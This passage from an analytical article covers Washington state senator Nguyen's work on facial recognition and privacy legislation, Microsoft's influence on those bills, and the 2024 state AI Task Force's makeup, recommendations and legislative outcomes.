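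The WIRED article has better evidence of Microsoft's influence. It found that the facial recognition rules in Nguyen's bill and in that year's privacy bill mostly matched suggestions the company had published in 2018. It also reported that Microsoft had helped draft a 2019 privacy bill that covered facial recognition, then opposed the House version, which added a requirement that companies certify before deployment that their technology worked equally well for all skin tones and genders. The 2020 law has no such requirement. It lets outsiders test the software and gives the vendor 90 days to respond, a rule Microsoft would presumably find easier to accept.

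Microsoft did support some limits on facial recognition, however. Smith publicly backed requiring police to get a warrant or court order before using the technology to follow someone everywhere, according to McClanahan (2020), in *"The Impact": President of Microsoft weighs in on data privacy bills*. Jameson Spivack of Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology told Quartz that getting ahead of calls for bans allows technology companies to "steer the conversation better". If that was Microsoft's strategy, it had reason to want a law with some real limits, because a law with none would have been a poor alternative to a ban.

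Nguyen said at the time that his bill came from concern about misuse of the technology and had nothing to do with his day job. He told WIRED that he would love not to have to work at Microsoft, but he had three children and a mortgage. He also said that the bill needed many votes besides his own, and that "I'm putting more regulation and oversight over the tech industry." The argument about votes is weak, since a prime sponsor chooses the text everyone else starts from. But his bill did add rules for a technology that was unregulated in most places, which makes his argument about regulation stronger.

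WIRED also reported that Nguyen said he had met representatives of large technology companies, including Microsoft. This seems to conflict with his claim in 2024 that he had never discussed legislative business with his employers. The statements could both be true if he did not count Microsoft's policy staff as his employer, or if the meetings did not concern legislative business.

After the Senate vote, Nguyen said that the companies producing the technology "don't care about the moral implications involved" and care about profit, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Senate passes Nguyen bill to regulate facial recognition technology* (2020). The criticism covered his own employer, Microsoft, which was selling facial recognition through its cloud service. By June 2020, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Google had announced that they would not supply the technology to police departments, hoping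 to push Congress to pass a national law.

### Results since 2021

It is hard to tell how well the law has worked, because it does not require anyone to collect all the agencies' reports or check which agencies failed to file. Police departments file with their own city councils, while state agencies file with a state board, which must post their reports on WaTech's *Facial Recognition* page.

*Federal aid is supercharging local WA police surveillance tech* (Block, 2023) is the most detailed investigation. Judges must report surveillance warrants to the state's Administrative Office of the Courts, which said it had received no such reports since the law passed. A Pierce County clerk looked through a batch of warrants and found none for this purpose, but King and Spokane counties could not search warrants by type. A supervising attorney in the King County Prosecutor's office was not aware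 of any and was confident he would have known.

The simplest explanation for the absence of reports is that police were not using facial recognition for surveillance. But judges report a warrant only after it expires or if they refuse it, so active warrants would not appear. There would also be no reports if police used the technology without asking for warrants, or if judges neglected to report them.

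Agencies with existing contracts also did not have to file anything until those contracts came up for renewal. Police in Auburn, Bellevue, Kirkland and Redmond had experimented with facial recognition since at least 2016, according to emails the ACLU published, but it was unclear whether they still used it. Lee told Block that there was no penalty for ignoring the transparency rules.

The Spokane County Sheriff's Office was more cautious. It bought video analysis software for $150,000 from a manufacturer that advertises facial recognition, but deputies said they had asked for that feature to be disabled. A county commissioner told colleagues it would not be used under the contract. The law may have encouraged this decision, though the deputies' reasons aren't reported. Software with the feature switched off probably falls outside the law, which defines a facial recognition service by how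 an agency uses it. If so, a department could buy the software without any public process and would need one only before turning on facial recognition.

Some places went further than the state. In 2021 Bellingham's voters banned city use of facial recognition, and King County banned it for county departments, though not for city police departments in the county. The state law seems to have changed little, as the state's privacy office was teaching agencies the same rules in November 2023.

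### The Washington Privacy Act

The privacy bills applied to companies and covered personal data generally. Reuven Carlyle, who then chaired the technology committee, led the work on all of them. The Senate passed the first, SB 5376, by 46 votes to 1 in 2019, but it died in the House. Nguyen did not sponsor it, according to the Washington State Legislature's *2SSB 5376* (2019). He was the second-named sponsor of the 2020 bill, SB 6281, which Bloomberg Law misnumbers as 6291.

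SB 6281 would have let Washington residents see the personal data a company held about them, correct it, delete it, and take a copy elsewhere. They could also have opted out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data. Carlyle gave the example of someone who takes a DNA test and later wants the company to delete the results. The company could refuse under existing law, but the bill would have required it to delete them.

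Only the attorney general could have enforced these rights. *Recapping Washington State's Privacy and Facial Recognition Bills* (2020), by the law firm Wiley, notes that the bill explicitly ruled out private lawsuits and set penalties of up to $7,500 per violation. If the DNA company ignored a request, the customer could have complained to the attorney general's office but could not have sued the company under the act.

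Carlyle had asked Nguyen to work on the bill partly to answer criticism from the left. He told Bloomberg Law that Nguyen had "enormous credibility" as a Vietnamese American with a background in technology. Nguyen accepted enforcement by the attorney general alone because technology companies opposed private lawsuits. The Senate again voted 46 to 1 for the bill, but on March 6 the House passed its own version 56 to 41. Carlyle and two other senators, but not Nguyen, were appointed to negotiate with the House, according to LegiScan's *WA SB6281* (2020). In a statement quoted by VentureBeat's *Washington Privacy Act fails in state legislature again* (2020), Carlyle said the talks failed over whether the attorney general or consumers in court should have the power to enforce the law.

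Nguyen's reasoning proved incomplete, because giving up private lawsuits kept Microsoft's support but the House would not pass the bill without them. In 2021, Carlyle and Nguyen again headed the list of sponsors, this time for SB 5062, which offered the same consumer rights. That bill also failed, and no version had become law by the time Carlyle retired.

### The argument over private lawsuits

Carlyle argued that Washington should rely on the attorney general because the state was starting from nothing. He told McClanahan that the attorney general could look for patterns of abuse by large companies, whereas private lawsuits would give control of enforcement to "thousands of lawyers". He promised to sponsor a right to sue if it became clear in the first few years that people needed one, and argued that such a right would be very hard to take away once the state had granted it.

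Illinois shows why companies worried. Its 2008 law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, lets people sue for up to $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless one. Courts there ruled in 2019 that plaintiffs did not need to show actual injury, and in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation. Under that reading, an employee who clocked in and out by face scan for 250 working days could in theory have claimed $500,000 for negligent violations.

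That is a good argument against damages on the Illinois model, but legislators could have capped them or allowed suits only for court orders, as the House proposed for agencies in SB 6280. Lee objected that the privacy bill "doesn't allow everyday people to use the courts to defend their privacy decisions", according to The Daily World's *Comprehensive privacy bill gets bipartisan support on first day of 2020 Legislature* (2020). The attorney general's office, which would have gained sole power to enforce the bill, also told the Senate committee that consumers should be able to sue, so it probably doubted that it could do all the enforcement itself.

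Industry lobbyists still used the Washington bill as a model for other states, and the laws that followed left enforcement to state attorneys general. Keir Lamont of the Future of Privacy Forum told Bloomberg Law that Virginia's 2021 privacy law was "clearly modeled on the Washington Privacy Act". The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the US PIRG Education Fund, both advocacy groups, gave Virginia's law an F in 2024. Caitriona Fitzgerald, who co-wrote their report, said the law let companies do whatever they liked with data as long as they disclosed it in their privacy policies. Nguyen helped make the model respectable among progressives in Washington, but apart from his testimony in Connecticut, there is little evidence that he promoted it in those other states.

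Washington itself took the opposite approach in 2023 with the My Health My Data Act, which covers health data held by companies. It requires them to get a person's specific, voluntary consent, and it lets people see and delete their data and sue over violations. Nguyen does not appear to have had a leading part in it. The act counts biometric data as health data, including images of a face from which software can extract a template. Customers may therefore be able to sue a shop that scans their faces without consent, a right similar to the one the House wanted when it amended Nguyen's bill in 2020.

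## The Artificial Intelligence Task Force

In 2024, Senate Bill 5838 created a task force to study AI and recommend legislation. Unlike the facial recognition law, it set no rules for software. Bob Ferguson, then the attorney general, requested the bill. Nguyen was its prime sponsor in the Senate, and Travis Couture, a Republican, introduced the companion bill, HB 1934, in the House. Hasegawa, who had led the bills on agencies' decisions, co-sponsored the Senate bill.

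### How the task force was set up

The law, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5838* (2024), provides for 19 members. The president of the Senate appoints a senator from each of the two largest caucuses, and the speaker of the House appoints two representatives in the same way. The attorney general appoints the other 15, who must have experience in technology policy:

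- four from the governor's office, the attorney general's office, WaTech and the state auditor
- one from a university or research institution with expertise in algorithms
- four from technology industry groups, business associations, retail and hospitality
- three from groups that speak for communities especially vulnerable to algorithmic bias
- three representing the LGBTQ+ community, organized labor and public safety

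The Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report E2SSB 5838* (2024) states that the task force has nine members but then lists all 19 seats. An earlier version of the bill had nine, so legislative staff probably forgot to update the number.

Task force members may form subcommittees on subjects such as health care, labor and consumer privacy. The members and the attorney general jointly choose who sits on each subcommittee, which must include at least one person with industry expertise and one from an advocacy group for communities vulnerable to bias.

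The law lists 17 topics for the task force to cover, including high-risk uses of AI, discrimination, training data, software that helps employers make decisions about workers, grants for innovation, and whether people harmed by AI have adequate legal remedies. It defines AI as technology that uses data to train statistical models, which excludes the simple formulas that had worried the 2021 workgroup.

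The task force had to submit three reports to the governor and legislature: a preliminary one by December 31, 2024, an interim one by December 1, 2025, and a final one by July 1, 2026. It could not issue rules, compel a company to answer questions, or penalize anyone, and the legislature did not have to respond to its recommendations.

### How the bill changed

The Washington State House of Representatives' staff analysis *HB 1934* (2024) describes an early version of the proposal that was mainly about generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Nguyen's committee then approved the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5838* (2024), which covered AI in general. The broader scope mattered because software that scores job applicants or benefit claims often doesn't generate content.

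| | HB 1934 as introduced | Senate committee's substitute | Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main subject | Generative AI | AI | AI |
| Members | Legislators, officials, tribes, industry, labor, advocates, academics | Nine: four legislators, four state officials, one academic | 19 |
| Final report | June 1, 2027 | November 1, 2025 | July 1, 2026 |
| What to propose | "Regulatory structures" requiring safeguards | "Regulatory structures" requiring safeguards | "Guidelines" to inform how people develop and use AI |
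| Security testing before release | All AI systems | All AI systems | High-risk systems |

The later changes made the bill friendlier to industry. The substitute cited facial recognition as a technology that harmed historically excluded groups, and criticized the industry for regulating itself. The law omits both statements and adds that Washington could become a center for AI. But the law also lists seven matters for study beyond the substitute's 10, and most of these concern possible harms, including discrimination and gaps in legal remedies.

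Some of the additions match requests that witnesses made at a House committee hearing, which staff summarized in a bill report by the Washington State Legislature (2024). Retail and hospitality groups wanted a guaranteed place for business, and the law gives each of those industries a seat. Supporters asked for a review of training data and at least two members from advocacy groups, and the law includes both. It does not require the public hearing they also wanted, but the task force later adopted bylaws that allow public comment at its meetings. The law did not restore the seats that HB 1934 had offered tribes, so the attorney general's office set up a separate advisory group for them.

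Opponents at the hearing said the attorney general's office was too partisan to run the task force and that the task force could lead to censorship. The concern about partisanship had some basis, since Ferguson had requested the bill and would choose 15 of the 19 members, but the law specified which interests those members had to represent. The task force could only make recommendations, so it had no power to censor anyone.

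The Senate first passed the bill on February 8, 2024, by 31 votes to 18. The House amended it and passed it 68 to 28 on February 29, and the Senate accepted the amendments 30 to 19 on March 4. Inslee signed it on March 18, and it took effect immediately.

### Nguyen's work on the task force

Ferguson wanted recommendations that would balance protection for residents with continued innovation, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office's *Inaugural Report of the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024). Nguyen had argued that legislatures react too slowly and that the state should start studying AI. He also testified for the bill in the House. The staff summary combines his testimony with that of the other supporters, who said the task force would help the state work out how AI fits into society, economic development and the review of bias.

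Ferguson announced the members on June 21, 2024. Nguyen held the Senate Democrats' seat. Other members included Couture, Katy Ruckle, Tee Sannon of the ACLU of Washington, and Ryan Harkins of Microsoft, who had testified alongside Nguyen for the facial recognition bill.

In October the members elected Nguyen to a six-person leadership committee that set priorities. He also joined the subcommittee on public safety and the one on industry, innovation, climate and energy. He was a member when the task force issued its first report, but he left the Senate in January 2025, before the task force voted on its later recommendations. Marko Liias, another Democratic sponsor of SB 5838, took his seat on the task force.

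### The preliminary report

The first report, released on December 30, 2024, made one recommendation, which concerned sexual abuse images of children. Earlier that year the legislature had extended its criminal laws to fabricated images, including AI-generated ones, but only if they showed an identifiable child. The task force recommended removing that condition. It argued that fabricated images take up police time even when they depict no real person, and make it harder to find actual victims. Witnesses had also warned that police may not be able to tell whether an image is real.

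This was a modest result for six months' work, although the members had spent much of that time writing bylaws and reorganizing subcommittees. They had created eleven subcommittees to cover the eight subjects named in the law, then merged them into eight.

### The interim report

The Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025) made eight recommendations. The broadest concerned high-risk AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, health, safety or basic rights. The task force wanted the legislature to regulate both the developers of these systems and the organizations that use them, such as a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan. Both would have to follow a recognized framework for managing risk, such as the one published by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They would have to look for problems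 such as bias, reduce them, and publish how they did so. The legislature would also consider banning some uses.

The recommendation is close to what Nguyen told GeekWire in 2024 about reviewing uses where a mistake could hurt someone. It leaves a similar gap because it does not name an enforcer or a penalty. If the bank published a thorough plan and ignored it, the rejected applicant would need to rely on another law.

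The members also wanted AI developers to publish where their training data came from, how much there was, how well it represented different groups, and how they had checked it for bias. Developers would not have to reveal trade secrets. That exception could matter a great deal because, as the task force noted, companies process training data with sophisticated proprietary methods.

The health care recommendation was more precise. Insurers often require doctors to get approval before providing a treatment, and some use AI to handle the requests. The proposal would let AI approve a request by itself, but only a licensed clinician could refuse, delay or change the treatment on grounds of medical necessity. The insurer would have to explain a refusal in plain language, and independent auditors would check the software. The rule is sensible because a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer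 money, while a mistaken refusal can leave a patient without care. It would still depend on clinicians examining the cases rather than accepting the software's advice, a weakness the ACLU had identified in the facial recognition law.

The task force proposed an advisory group of employers, workers and others to write guiding principles for AI in the workplace. It also said that employers should disclose AI they use to monitor, discipline, dismiss or promote workers, should not base important decisions on it alone, and should give workers a way to appeal. It recommended that police publicly disclose the AI tools they use, and that any officer who files an AI-assisted report sign a statement that they have checked it for errors.

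The police recommendation met the most opposition, passing by 11 votes to 3. The recommendations on NIST's principles and on training data each drew one vote against, and nobody voted against the other five. The task force published how each member voted but not the dissenters' reasons.

Christine Brewer, a lobbyist for an insurance trade group, tracked what became of the recommendations. Insurers have an interest in the outcome, but the totals in Brewer's *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report* (2026) match the attorney general's. The vote column below shows members for, against and abstaining.

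| Recommendation | Vote | Result by August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt NIST's principles for trustworthy AI | 13–1–1 | No bill |
| Publish information about training data | 14–1–2 | HB 1168 stalled |
| Manage and disclose the risks of high-risk AI | 13–0–2 | HB 2157 and SB 6284 stalled |
| Spend more on science, technology and AI education | 14–0–1 | No bill |
| Let only clinicians refuse care | 15–0–1 | SB 5395 enacted |
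| Write principles for AI at work | 13–0–2 | Proposed amendment to HB 1833 rejected |
| Disclose police use of AI | 11–3–1 | Partly enacted in SB 6002, for license plate readers only |
| Fund AI innovation through grants | 14–0–1 | HB 1833 passed the House but not the Senate |

### The final report

The final report came out on time, on July 1, 2026. It added two recommendations that members had adopted on April 24, bringing the total to 11. One was to create a permanent advisory body on AI and emerging technology, though as of August there was no bill to create one. The other was to regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a friendship or romance. The task force published the report with a review of existing AI law and a survey of Washington workers, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General.

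The members rejected three other proposals at the April meeting, according to Citizen Portal's *AI task force backs standing advisory body* (2026). One would have required six months' notice to unions before important changes involving generative AI, another would have offered guidance on data centers, and the third would have strengthened public employees' right to bargain over AI. The union notice proposal reportedly failed 8 to 9. The article is an AI-generated summary that gets the day of the week wrong, so its vote counts may also be wrong. If the counts are roughly right, the task force could agree on general principles for workplaces but not on a specific duty that would cost employers money.

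### Washington's AI laws of 2025 and 2026

Only one AI bill passed in 2025, HB 1205, which made it a crime to knowingly distribute a forged digital likeness of someone in order to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate. The bill was not one of the task force's recommendations. Bills that stalled that year would have let public employees' unions bargain over AI, regulated employers' use of technology, and banned landlords from using algorithms to fix rents.

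In 2026, the legislature enacted SB 5105 on fabricated abuse images, SB 5395 on insurers' decisions, HB 2225 on companion chatbots, and the license plate reader law. It also passed HB 1170 on detecting and disclosing AI-generated content, but that bill did not come from a task force recommendation.

The attorney general's office counts four recommendations as wholly or partly enacted, but this probably overstates the task force's influence. SB 5395 was already before the Senate when the members endorsed the idea in September 2025, though their support may have helped it later. HB 2225 became law before they voted to recommend regulating chatbots. SB 5105 is the clearest case of influence, since it followed the recommendation in the first report. Nguyen can take some credit for creating the task force, but he did not sponsor these laws, and most of them began after he left the Senate.

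The bills closest to the disputes of Nguyen's Senate years were HB 2157, by Representative Cindy Ryu, and SB 6284, by Liias, but neither passed. HB 2157 would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in areas such as hiring, lending, insurance, housing and school admissions. A landlord whose screening software unfairly rejected Black applicants could have faced a court order to stop, but not damages. In 2020, the House had wanted a similar limit on lawsuits over agencies' use of facial recognition. The limit in HB 2157 would have addressed companies' main complaint about the Illinois law, which was its large damages.

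Brewer expects both bills to return in 2027, along with a rather different proposal from Representative Clyde Shavers, a task force member. His summer 2026 draft would presumptively shield AI companies from product liability if they tested for risks, disclosed them, and added safeguards to products likely to reach children. Under the draft, the Department of Commerce, which Nguyen used to lead, would let companies test systems for up to 18 months with relief from some regulations.

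### Whether the task force delayed regulation

Legislators can use a task force to put off regulation by telling anyone who proposes a rule to wait for the report. Washington had already paid for a study of automated decisions in 2021, and then passed none of the bills that followed. The usual reply is that legislators needed to learn about AI before they could regulate it well. GeekWire's *Washington state lawmakers pass bill to create task force to guide policy* described the task force's purpose as helping them understand the technology's benefits and risks.

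HB 1951, a 2024 House bill on algorithmic discrimination, failed in the same session in which the legislature told the task force to study that problem. SB 5838 describes algorithmic discrimination as unjustified treatment or effects from the use of AI that disfavor people because of race, sex, disability or another protected trait. The timing suggests that the task force may have delayed regulation, but does not prove it. Hasegawa's bills had failed repeatedly before anyone proposed an AI task force, although they covered agencies rather than companies.

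Colorado's experience also suggests that a state can study AI and legislate on it at the same time. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General listed Colorado among the states whose legislatures had created AI task forces or commissions. Colorado still enacted a law in 2024 requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent bias in high-risk systems. Washington's legislature kept passing narrower AI laws while its task force was at work.

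The argument about expertise is strongest for those narrower laws. The members found a flaw in the law on fabricated images and proposed changing a few words, which the legislature did. The argument is weaker for companies' automated decisions, because legislators had a detailed recommendation on high-risk AI by December 2025, which no task force member had voted against, and still did not pass HB 2157 or SB 6284 in the next session. That session lasted only 60 days, so they may have needed more time. But lack of knowledge was probably not the main obstacle, and HB 1951 might well have failed in 2024 even without a task force.
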